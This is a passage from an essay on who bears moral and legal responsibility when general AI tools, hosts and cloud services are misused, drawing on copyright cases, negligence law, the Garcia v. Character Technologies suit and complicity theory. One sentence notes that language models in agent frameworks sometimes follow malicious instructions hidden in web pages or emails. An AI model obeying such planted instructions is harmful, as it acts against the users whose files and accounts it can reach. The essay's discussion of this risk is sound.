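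In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let the claim go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), explains that he looked at the scripts rather than the toolkit around them. If the authors' allegations were true, the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, so they could count as tailored to it. Writing and distributing code that downloads copyrighted files could also count as inducement, because advertising is only one way of encouraging people to infringe. And Nvidia plausibly knew what was in the dataset, because it had trained its own models on it. Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to try again. They had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using infringing material.

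The judge ruled at an early stage, when the court must assume that the allegations are true, so nobody has yet proved what the scripts were for. The authors have since won permission to add claims about distribution. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases, reports that the hearing on whether the authors can sue on behalf of a larger class will not take place until August 2027.

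Even so, Tigar's approach seems fairer. Otherwise, a maker could excuse a harmful function by putting it inside a large, useful package. But judging the parts separately is also difficult, because any tool seems to have a single purpose if it is divided finely enough. A function that locates faces in a photograph looks innocent until it is combined with one that replaces clothing with skin. Perhaps a sensible unit to judge is the smallest piece that a maker offers for use by itself, such as a script with its own instructions. By that standard, Hugging Face would not be at fault over a general image editor, but whoever published a Space built to undress people would be. It is less clear whether Hugging Face would also be at fault for hosting that Space, because it mostly hosts other people's scripts, whereas Nvidia allegedly wrote its own.

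Another court has already read *Cox* as leaving room for claims against suppliers who ignore complaints. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer alleged that the company did nothing after more than 100 notices about specific pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that the judge let the claims proceed and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage its users from infringing. That ruling also assumed the allegations were true, and it fits uneasily with Thomas's opinion, since ignoring a notice is not a specific act of encouragement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that *Cox* will generally make it harder to win suits against companies whose tools other people use to infringe, including AI companies.

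### Generality as evidence

The justices in *Grokster* held that a court may not infer a bad purpose merely because someone designed or sold a product with substantial lawful uses, but may consider other evidence of purpose. Holders of the intent view sometimes go further than this ruling and treat a tool's generality as proof of the maker's innocence.

In the invented example from earlier, the chance that someone who had installed PyTorch was making sexual deepfakes was one in 10,000. If a cloud provider receives a complaint with the victim's name, copies of the images and logs connecting them to one account, it can be almost certain that the account was used to make them, though its service is as general as before. Generality is therefore a good explanation of why PyTorch's developers cannot know about a particular user, but a poor excuse for a cloud provider that does know.

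If being nearly certain of a harm counts as intending it, as in Sotomayor's account, PyTorch's developers might seem to intend abuse, because with millions of users someone is almost certainly committing it. She avoided this result by asking whether Cox had intended to aid specific instances of infringement. Under that test, near-certainty about one customer might be enough, but statistical certainty that someone among many users is causing harm would not be. This distinction spares library developers without excusing a host that keeps a proven abuser as a customer, and it seems to fit most people's judgements better than Thomas's rule does.

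Defenders of this view reply that complaints are often wrong or vague, and that if ignoring one makes a company an accomplice, the company will probably cut off anyone who attracts a few. A whole student residence might lose its service because of one resident. Ochoa, who dislikes the majority's reasoning, still agrees that losing internet access is too severe a penalty for alleged copyright infringement. These risks are a strong reason to demand good evidence and moderate responses, such as deleting one file before closing an account, but they don't show that a company with good evidence may do nothing.

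They can also say that a legislature should spell out what hosts must do. The 1998 copyright law is a model, because it protects a host that removes infringing material promptly after a proper notice, without requiring it to search for more. A clear duty to remove material burdens hosts less than the threat of being called accomplices, and it may help victims sooner. But anyone who accepts such a duty concedes that makers can owe something to victims they never meant to hurt. That leaves only the claim that nobody is complicit in a wrong without intending it.

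The argument from the user's free choice has a similar limit. In *Stansbie v. Troman*, an English case of 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The thief chose freely, but the court held the decorator liable because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. Someone else's free choice relieves a person of responsibility only if that person had no duty to guard against it. The argument therefore protects a library's developers only if they had no such duty. The best reasons for thinking they had none are practical ones, that they can't see misuse and couldn't stop it if they did, whereas a host can do both.

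### Whether substitutes excuse a supplier

The claim that others would supply the tool is sometimes true. After Napster closed, Grokster and StreamCast almost immediately tried to attract its users. But the claim can be a weak excuse. In their case, the Supreme Court treated the attempt to replace Napster as evidence of bad intent.

The argument that "another company would have hosted it" is also in tension with the argument from free choice. People who blame the user for choosing the abuse are judging people by what they themselves did, but this argument defends an actual choice by pointing to one that somebody else might have made. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, knowing that if he refuses it will go to someone more enthusiastic. If only outcomes matter, George should probably accept. Williams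 thought this missed something, because it would be George's own work that went into the weapons. The intent view requires caring about who did what, so its holders have good reason to side with Williams.

Defenders of this view can reply that the argument is about duties, not blame. It would be pointless to demand that PyTorch's developers withdraw their library when copies are already widespread, and withdrawal would hurt lawful users. That seems right for downloadable components, at least after release. Before release, the maker's duty depends on what the component adds. Another framework for general arithmetic gives an abuser nothing new, but the first program that makes a difficult abuse easy may save them months of work.

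The excuse that users could go elsewhere is weaker for hosted services. Substitutes are rarely perfect, and a user who has to find another site, buy a graphics card or learn to run a model at home may give up. Business ties in computing and hardware are concentrated among a few companies, so a refusal by several large ones would leave even a determined customer with fewer options. Hugging Face and Civitai could each defend hosting the same files by pointing to the other, but that defence would hold only while the other site kept them up.

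## The view that makers answer for harm they can foresee and prevent

On this view, a maker is responsible for misuse if a reasonable person in the same position would have expected that kind of harm and taken a precaution that the maker did not take. Hugging Face could have deleted a model whose file name revealed its purpose, whereas PyTorch's developers had nothing comparable to delete. That difference matters more than what either maker intended. A host can therefore wrong the woman in the photographs by being careless, even if nobody who works there wishes her harm.

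Negligence law contains the most detailed version of this idea. It is part of tort law, the area of civil law that lets people sue over injuries. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today.

### What a victim has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. American courts usually find a duty when the defendant's own activity creates a risk of physical harm to others. They must also show breach, meaning that the defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done with the knowledge available at the time, and causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken care. Finally, the harm must be of the foreseeable kind that made the conduct careless. Handing a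 child a loaded shotgun is careless because the child may shoot someone. If she drops it on her foot and breaks a toe, whoever gave it to her is not liable for that injury, because any heavy object could have caused it.

Suppose a host receives three complaints about a Space that undresses people in photographs, but leaves the Space online. A month later, a man uses it on a photograph of a colleague. Removing the Space would have taken a few minutes, and the complaints described exactly this kind of harm, so the breach is easy to argue. Causation is harder, because the colleague has to show that the man used that Space and would not have found another if it had been removed.

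Duty may be the hardest part of a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law protects people against purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, and deepfakes rarely cause physical injury. A 1996 US statute also blocks most claims that treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty so that developers must take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. That would help a person defrauded by a chatbot more than a person harmed by someone using an image editor. Victims of deepfakes may thus lose in an American court even where the host plainly did too little. The moral claim that the host owed them care doesn't depend on the outcome in court, but it has to be modeled on cases about other kinds of injury.

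### Crimes by other people

In the example, a man's deliberate act comes between the host's carelessness and the harm. Older cases often treated such an act as breaking the chain of causation. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol, a bystander struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. Kentucky's highest court thought the railway could be liable if the bystander had carelessly lit a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railway had no reason to expect arson.

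Courts now usually ask whether the risk of such a crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. If it was, the criminal's free choice is no defence, which is why the decorator who left the front door unlocked had to pay for the stolen jewellery. *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corporation* (1970) is a closer parallel to hosting. A landlord in Washington had let the building's security lapse despite knowing of repeated assaults and robberies in the shared hallways, and an intruder then attacked a tenant there. A federal appeals court held the landlord liable because the tenants could not guard the hallways, while the landlord could and knew that they needed guarding. The court required the landlord to take reasonable steps, not to guarantee anyone's safety.

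Hugging Face is in something like the landlord's position, since it controls the place where the abuse happens and has received reports of it. PyTorch's developers are more like the company that sold the bricks, since they supplied material but don't control the place where the abuse happens.

Judges are reluctant to extend this reasoning to ordinary commerce. Shops that sell cars and guns can predict that some buyers will misuse them. But the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, which Ramakrishnan quotes, advises judges to consider the public interest before they let juries decide whether a shop should have screened its customers. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a valid driving licence. Such rulings cover a whole category of cases, so if a court held that developers of general numerical libraries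 have no duty to screen users, maintainers could have later claims dismissed early and would not have to defend their conduct at trial each time.

### What a precaution is worth

How much care is reasonable depends partly on what it costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of keeping someone aboard was less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Economists now apply this test to each precaution separately, comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent.

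Suppose misuse of an image tool causes an expected $2 million of harm a year, and a check that blocks abusive requests costs $200,000 a year to run. If the maker hosts the tool, the check runs on the maker's computers, where users can't remove it. Some users still disguise their requests or go elsewhere, so the check prevents 40% of the harm. That is worth $800,000, four times the cost, so the maker ought to install it. If the tool is downloadable code, users can delete the check, and any one of them can share the altered copy with everyone else. The check then stops only people who don't know how to remove it or don't bother, and it prevents 3% of the harm. That is worth $60,000, less than the check costs, so leaving it out is not careless.

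The $200,000 should be compared with the harm the check would prevent. Comparing it with the whole $2 million is a common mistake that would make the check seem obligatory for both tools. The cost of a precaution also includes the trouble it causes lawful users. Blocking some innocent edits would excuse the host from running the check only if the lost edits were worth more than $600,000, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of running the check.

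The result for downloadable code would change if the expected harm rose to $10 million. Preventing 3% of it would then be worth $300,000, and the developers ought to include the check even though most abusers would delete it. The expected harm from a very popular tool might be that high. The test therefore gives makers of downloadable code a strong defence in ordinary cases but does not exempt them altogether.

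With these figures, the host is careless if it leaves out the check, but each victim can show only a 40% chance that the check would have prevented their harm. Civil courts normally require more than 50%, so every victim might lose without other evidence, such as a log of a crudely worded request, that the check would have stopped the particular user who harmed them. A regulator could order the host to install the check without proving that it would have protected any particular victim.

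The test has well-known weaknesses. It requires someone to put a price on humiliation, and it ignores who can pay. A volunteer project with no income may not have $200,000 to spend. Courts generally hold poor defendants to the same standard as rich ones, but it seems morally fair to expect less of volunteers, at least when no cheaper precaution exists.

Some scholars would make AI developers pay for certain harms even if they had been careful, a rule called strict liability. Ramakrishnan objects that developers would then bear all the costs of their work while much of the benefit went to other people. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Few people would think the developer should pay for having taught well. The objection is stronger for shared libraries. If Langenkamp is even roughly right that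 machine-learning software returned far more than it cost, most of that value went to users who paid its makers nothing. A library with no revenue could not survive a duty to compensate everyone its users hurt.

Strict liability can also lead a company to take too little care when the possible harm exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster from the more profitable release would cause five trillion dollars of damage instead of one trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer release because it might avoid liability altogether by being careful.

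### Makers of parts

Product liability, the part of tort law that deals with injuries from defective goods, has a rule for suppliers whose work ends up inside someone else's product. Under this component-part doctrine, set out in section 5 of the Restatement's volume on products, a supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm. The Restatement explains that blaming the supplier of a sound part merely because someone else put it to a dangerous use would be unjust and inefficient.

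If a compiler error makes a medical program miss tumours, the compiler is a defective part. If the compiler works but the hospital's supplier trained the program on the wrong patients, the compiler's developers are not liable unless they took a substantial part in designing the program. Ordinary technical advice alone does not count as substantial participation. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida held that designing car seats together with the manufacturer Saturn did not by itself make a company a substantial participant, since most parts have to fit the product they go into.

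Suppliers of raw materials have even more protection. Under the Restatement, sand or gravel can be contaminated but can't be defectively designed, and a bad decision about how to use it is the responsibility of whoever made that decision. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants from it. DuPont knew what Vitek was making and had told it that Teflon was not made for medical use. The implants broke up inside patients, and after Vitek went bankrupt, many of those patients sued DuPont. Federal appeals courts repeatedly ruled for DuPont on similar reasoning, largely because Vitek was the implant specialist and could judge whether the material was suitable. Other suppliers still grew nervous, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect companies that sell materials for implants. Code that multiplies arrays of numbers is about as close to a raw material as software gets,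 and PyTorch's developers know much less about their users than DuPont knew about Vitek.

A maker may still have to warn people about dangers. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* (2021), an article from an American law firm, gives the usual rule that suppliers must warn about the risks of their own product but not about those of the systems others build it into. The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception for cases at sea in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold the Navy pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly, and the Navy added the asbestos to much of the equipment after delivery. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families argued that the manufacturers should have warned the crews.

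The lower court had held that a manufacturer could be liable if it was foreseeable that someone would use asbestos with its equipment. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that people can foreseeably combine a product with countless others, and that a duty to imagine and warn about every combination would burden manufacturers and give users too many warnings. Six justices also rejected the manufacturers' argument that they had no duty to warn about parts they had not supplied. They held that a manufacturer must warn when its product requires a part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The rule also applies when a manufacturer tells customers to add the dangerous part, or when the product would be useless without it.

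Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two others, thought the company that makes the dangerous item should give the warning. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn buyers about processed meat. The majority limited its rule to maritime law, which has long given sailors special protection, so courts in other cases need not follow it.

Even if they did, PyTorch would be a poor candidate for a duty to warn, because it works well without anything dangerous. An agent framework is a better candidate because it is useless without a language model, and language models sometimes follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email. A new user who connects one to a company's files may not know this, so the framework's developers should warn about it prominently. Such a warning protects users from accidents but does little about misuse, because someone making a sexual deepfake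 already knows what it is for, and the woman depicted won't see the warning.

It is also unclear whether these rules cover software. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, whereas the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts it as a product. Even if American courts also treat software as a product, Ramakrishnan expects product liability not to cover many open-source releases, because it depends on commercial sale or distribution.

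### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Although she alleged a defective product rather than misuse, her claims against Google tested how far responsibility extends to a supplier of models, hardware and cloud services.

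The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, after employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. The founders left that year. Google allegedly contributed technology to their new company, and from May 2023 it supplied the processors that ran the company's model. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the model and rehired both founders. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and asked the court to dismiss the claims.

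On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. Judge Anne Conway first drew a distinction that matters to open projects. If Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology like LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. She cited a ruling that drug companies do not supply a component to a generic rival that copies their label.

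But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app would not exist without Google's processors. Conway thought this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Garcia alleged that the chatbot's human-like manner was a defect that made Sewell take its words too seriously.

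The order's reasoning about processors is its weakest part. A company that rents out computers doesn't normally help design what its customers run on them, even when they badly need the computers. If that need were enough, every cloud provider would count as integrating itself into the large models its customers run.

The claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies required actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Conway relied on allegations that Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, from which a court could infer that Google knew the app was defective. She accepted that routine business services don't count as substantial help, citing *Taamneh*, in which Twitter had given the Islamic State the same service as everyone else. But Google had allegedly offered its services only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies'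 needs.

Two industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, filed a brief supporting Google's request for an immediate appeal and a pause in the case. They argued that *Taamneh* requires intentional participation in a wrong, and that companies would hesitate to offer basic internet services if selling cloud computing could make them accomplices. That objection has less force here because Conway said ordinary cloud services were not enough. She let the claim proceed because of the alleged tailoring and Google's unusual history with the founders. Still, large customers often negotiate special terms, so a rule that treats any customisation as a sign of complicity would reach many innocent contracts.

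On negligence, Conway applied Florida's test, which imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others and can control it. She found that the defendants had created such a zone by releasing the app to the public. This part of the order treats the defendants as a group and does not explain how Google could have controlled an app that another company released. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, adds that Florida sets a low threshold for duty and that other states might decide the same facts differently.

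A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must take the plaintiff's allegations as true and ask only whether they make a plausible claim. Nobody had yet shown that Google's technology was in the app, that Google had adapted its cloud service to the company's needs or that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Law professor Eric Goldman noted on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that Google might have had evidence that someone fixed the problems after 2021, which would undermine the inference that Google knew of a defect. He also feared that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for what they build. The order does not go that far, because a supplier of a sound part is liable only if it substantially participates in integrating the part into the product.

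The evidence never came to trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms or ask to reopen it. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Google and both founders as well as Character.AI. Lawyers can use the order to see what to allege against an upstream supplier, but it doesn't show whether a jury would agree, and it does not bind other courts.

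### Is everything foreseeable?

One objection to Conway's test is that even makers far upstream can expect some misuse, so a duty based on foresight seems to make every maker responsible for nearly everything. The online essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* quotes a reader who thought that manufacturers were not responsible for making cars, ladders or knives "robust to misuse", and that saying otherwise ignored people's freedom to choose how they use things. The essayist had once agreed but no longer did.

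Defenders of the foresight view can answer that a maker has a duty only if it can foresee a fairly specific risk and has a workable precaution against it. The landlord in *Kline* knew about attacks in particular hallways and could have guarded them. A city's brick suppliers also know that people commit crimes in buildings, but they know nothing about any particular building and could do nothing useful if they did. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *DeVries* when it rejected mere foreseeability as the test but kept a duty to warn about combinations that the equipment required. Even a supporter of broad liability for AI companies, writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks some contributions are too remote, such as when a leading laboratory publishes details of how it trained a model, which helps rivals catch up and pushes everyone to take more risks.

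PyTorch's developers can neither foresee nor prevent particular harmful uses of the library, and a cloud provider can usually do both only after a well-documented complaint. Someone who writes a script for fitting image models to faces can foresee that people may use it to make sexual deepfakes. They can do little once the script is out, but before release they can take simple precautions, such as leaving out examples that use photographs of real people without their consent.

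If specific knowledge brings responsibility, makers may prefer not to study the dangers of their products. Google's research into LaMDA's dangers became Garcia's main evidence that Google knew of a defect, and a company that had never done such research would have been harder to sue for aiding. Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits, because society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own systems.

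Negligence reduces the problem because it depends on what a maker should have known as well as what it knew. That implies some duty to check for harm, which often takes little effort. A host could repeat AI Forensics' test of the popular image editors in an afternoon, so it can't reasonably claim not to know the result.

### When liability raises harm

In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, making suppliers pay for misuse can leave society better off without reducing the harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) explains that AI providers sell the same service at the same price to ordinary productive users, to attackers and to the targets defending themselves against those attackers.

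Liability raises the providers' costs, which they will probably pass on in their prices. Attackers and defenders then both buy less. In the model, attacks succeed as often as before and attackers earn as much, but the two sides waste fewer resources fighting each other. For example, using invented figures, if an attacker and a bank each cut their use from 100 hours of computing to 80, the bank is as safe as before and 40 hours are free for other uses.

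Compensation works in the other direction, because a bank that expects the provider to cover part of its losses has less reason to defend itself, so more attacks succeed and attackers earn more. If the saved effort is worth $3 million and the extra attacks cost $1 million, society gains $2 million even though harm has gone up. The higher price also drives away some productive users, and if that loss exceeds $2 million, the liability is not worthwhile. The level of liability that Gans finds best balances these effects. When a single provider controls the market and the customers on both sides of the contest stay the same, that level can be partial but is never full, provided the service is worth offering at all.

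More competition between providers can lower the best level of liability, but whenever it does, the target still defends itself at the new level. A companion paper, *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans 2026), considers giving a bank access to a new model before attackers get it. Stronger liability makes the bank search harder for weaknesses in its software, but an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, so partial liability can again be best. The best level of liability is at least as high with a longer head start as with a shorter one, because the bank can respond while the attacker still lacks access.

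These results are about computer security and do not transfer easily to other kinds of misuse. The woman in the photographs can't defend herself by buying more of the same service, so she and her abuser are not in a wasteful contest that a higher price could end, though a higher price might discourage him. The mechanism also does not work for a free library, which has no price to raise.

The model's account of guardrails is more widely useful. Gans supposes that providers can install safeguards that block attackers without affecting productive users. Under strong competition, society is then better off if every provider installs them, but if liability is too low, each provider gains by removing its own. High enough liability can keep all the safeguards in place when there are many productive users. A rule requiring every provider to have safeguards achieves the same result without liability.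 Image hosts may also be tempted to go without filters, since a site that filters alone could lose visitors to one that doesn't. Its managers may reasonably say that they would filter if the others had to.

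## The view that everyone who builds a shared tool shares responsibility

Managers who would filter only if their rivals had to are shifting the blame, and almost everyone behind a deepfake can do the same. The uploader can blame the host, the host can blame the company that trained the image model, and that company can blame the people who wrote the framework. All of them can blame the user. Those who believe in shared responsibility answer that other people's parts in a wrong do not cancel one's own. They hold that everyone who helps to build or run a shared tool bears some responsibility for what people do with it, though the abuser bears far more and each helper's share depends on the part they played. Some hold this even about helpers who meant no harm and whose absence would have changed nothing.

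### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Thompson thought the usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge or the institution as a whole, distorted responsibility. He proposed judging each person by whether they helped cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

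In large organisations, one employee can often replace another, so employees can easily say "someone else would have done it". Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everybody. PyTorch's developers could say that TensorFlow would have served someone who misused their library equally well, and TensorFlow's developers could say the same about PyTorch. If both excuses hold, nobody is answerable for supplying the software. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no substitute been available.

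By that test, PyTorch is only one of many causes of the images. Thompson picks out the causes that matter by looking for people who failed in a duty. An oil executive who neglected safety may have done less to cause a spill than the workers on the rig, but still deserves a large share of the blame.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies the problem of many hands to machine learning. It builds on a 1996 paper by one of its co-authors, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which she found the problem at four levels of computing. No single person in a company makes every decision about a product. Separate groups of engineers write different parts of it and rely on parts from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. The hardware may also be at fault, and engineers can struggle to tell whether the code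 or the machine failed.

Machine-learning toolkits add to the difficulty because many now contain trained models as well as algorithms. A developer who adapts one of these models inherits the choices of everyone who collected its data, designed it and trained it. Cooper and colleagues think that when a developer applies a general-purpose model to a particular task and gets a bad result, the model's creators may share the blame if they never said what it was suitable for. The researchers regard tracing a harm back through the chain of contributors as a solvable technical problem. They suggest checks at every stage, and strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm.

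Most of their examples are errors, such as a biased model or a missed tumour, where nobody knows whose choice went wrong. But in a case of misuse like that of the woman in the photographs, the victim may know exactly who made the images, and the difficulty is judging how much responsibility those who helped him bear. Whoever ran the image editor or stored the adapted model would be best placed to prevent the harm to her, so this form of strict liability would probably not apply to the framework's developers.

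### Taking part in a wrong

Philosophers discuss these helpers in terms of complicity, which is moral responsibility for knowingly contributing to another person's wrong. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, describes two common-sense assumptions that make it hard to hold such helpers responsible. The first is that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and the second is that they are accountable only if they could control whether it happened.

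In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) argues that the gravest harms of modern life come from groups in which individuals rarely make a difference. If people were accountable only for harms they made a difference to, nobody would be accountable for these. In the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, for example, so many aircraft took part that the firestorm would have happened even if any one crew had not flown. Kutz thinks each crew member is still accountable, because each intended to take part in the raid. The next chapter, *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000), argues that anyone who intentionally participates is accountable in some form, but that the right response to them depends on their role and on who is responding.

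Kutz's account works well for organised abuse. Suppose twenty students run a chat group that makes and trades sexual images of a classmate, and one of them only collects her photographs, which any of the others could have done. That student is still accountable for what the group did, because they meant to take part.

PyTorch's developers intend to take part in building PyTorch, but they are not part of any plan to abuse anyone. *Problematic Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) treats aiding a wrong without intending to promote it as a separate problem, called facilitation. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) proposes widening Kutz's principle to cover people who participate knowingly. Even the wider principle fits library developers badly, because the thousands of people who use PyTorch to make deepfakes mostly act separately, so there is no collective wrong for the developers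 to join. It better fits people who share scripts and models for digitally undressing women and know what the others are doing with them.

Gardner, a legal philosopher who debated complicity with Kutz in 2005, gives more weight than Kutz does to the difference people make. He reasons that it would be best if nobody committed wrongs, so anyone who can prevent some of them has a reason to do so. On this view, makers who can stop misuse bear more responsibility than those who cannot.

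Claudia Lepora and Robert Goodin give a more detailed account in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They distinguish people who are merely complicit from those, such as the lookout at a bank robbery, who share in planning or carrying out a wrong. People are complicit if they knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong, and if their help could have made a difference to it. They don't need to share the wrongdoer's aims.

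Lepora and Goodin then ask how bad the wrong was, how responsible the helper was for helping, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility depends on what the helper knew and how freely they acted. Contribution depends on, among other things, how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether the helper could have undone it. Lepora and Goodin multiply the first three factors, so a helper who knew nothing and had no reason to know scores zero, however useful the help was. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame separately.

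In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith compares Kutz's account with Lepora and Goodin's and raises an objection to Kutz's that favours theirs. Like software suppliers, shoppers may help wrongdoers whose plans they never joined.

Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity can be the right choice. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, people who had organised the killing controlled many of the refugee camps across the border and took a share of the food that aid agencies delivered. Some agencies left, while others stayed because hungry families depended on them. Those who stayed were complicit to some degree, but that doesn't settle whether they should have left. A free library also helps both innocent people and wrongdoers, though the innocent make up a much larger share of its users than the aid agencies could be sure of among the people they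 fed.

### A maintainer and a cloud provider

Suppose a maintainer speeds up PyTorch's optimisation code, and a cloud provider rents a processor to the man making the deepfakes. The wrong is the same in both cases and neither shares his purpose, so the comparison depends on what each knows, how close each is to the wrong, and how much difference each makes to it.

The maintainer knows that some users abuse the library but can't identify any of them. The cloud provider starts out in much the same position, but it can learn nearly everything it needs to know from a well-documented complaint. Its responsibility therefore changes over time, while the maintainer's stays about the same.

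The maintainer is less closely connected to the abuse than the provider is. Several other people make free choices between the maintainer's work and the abuse, and the maintainer's part ended when the code was published. The provider's machines do the work during the abuse itself, and the provider keeps helping the man for as long as it leaves his account open.

The difference each makes is harder to judge. Faster arithmetic might save the man a minute or two. He needs the rented processor only briefly, and if one provider closes his account he can try another. But losing an account and whatever he stored on it is still a bigger obstacle than slower arithmetic, and the provider can close the account whenever it has the evidence.

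Multiplying the factors gives the maintainer a tiny share of the blame and the provider a share that grows sharply after the complaint. This seems right for one abuser, but with many abusers it gives a result that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose that a provider knowingly serving one abuser deserves one unit of blame, and that the maintainer deserves a thousandth of a unit for each abuser. If 50,000 people misuse PyTorch, the maintainer gets 50 units, fifty times as much as the provider.

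Blame based on merely statistical knowledge of misuse has to be weighed against the good that the same act does. The faster code also helps millions of lawful users, and the maintainer cannot help them without helping the abusers. This defence no longer works if the maintainer could help the abusers less without much burden on everyone else. Weighing the good is a better answer than saying that merely statistical knowledge does not count at all, which removes the problem but also any reason for the maintainer to think about misuse.

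### What engineers regard as their job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The interviews covered the kinds of questions found in responsible AI guidelines, such as whom a system might harm. The participants readily agreed that harm occurred, but they usually thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job.

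Who participants held responsible depended on their own place in the chain. An academic who had developed a general method for optimising models thought people could abuse it only in the ways they could abuse any machine learning. Another participant compared the work to making machinery that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun."

Further along the chain, an engineer who had built translation demonstrations did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework they were built on. He also did not expect to fix biased translations, because he thought any engineer who used his work would know about bias and the client who launched the service had the final responsibility. A technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality software to the defence industry was much nearer to the people affected, but he was still glad that programme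 managers dealt with customers and left him to the engineering.

Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that hide their inner workings. A programmer can use PyTorch without knowing how it multiplies arrays, and its developers can improve it without knowing what the programmer is making. This lets many strangers work together. Widder and Nafus think the habit of ignoring what lies outside one's own part extends from code to people. Companies reinforce this habit when they hand ethics paperwork to contractors or give engineers no time to do it.

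Growth in the number of clients has a similar effect. A researcher working on an open-source framework said he knew all its clients at the time and that none of them did harm, but he doubted anyone could keep track once there were 10,000.

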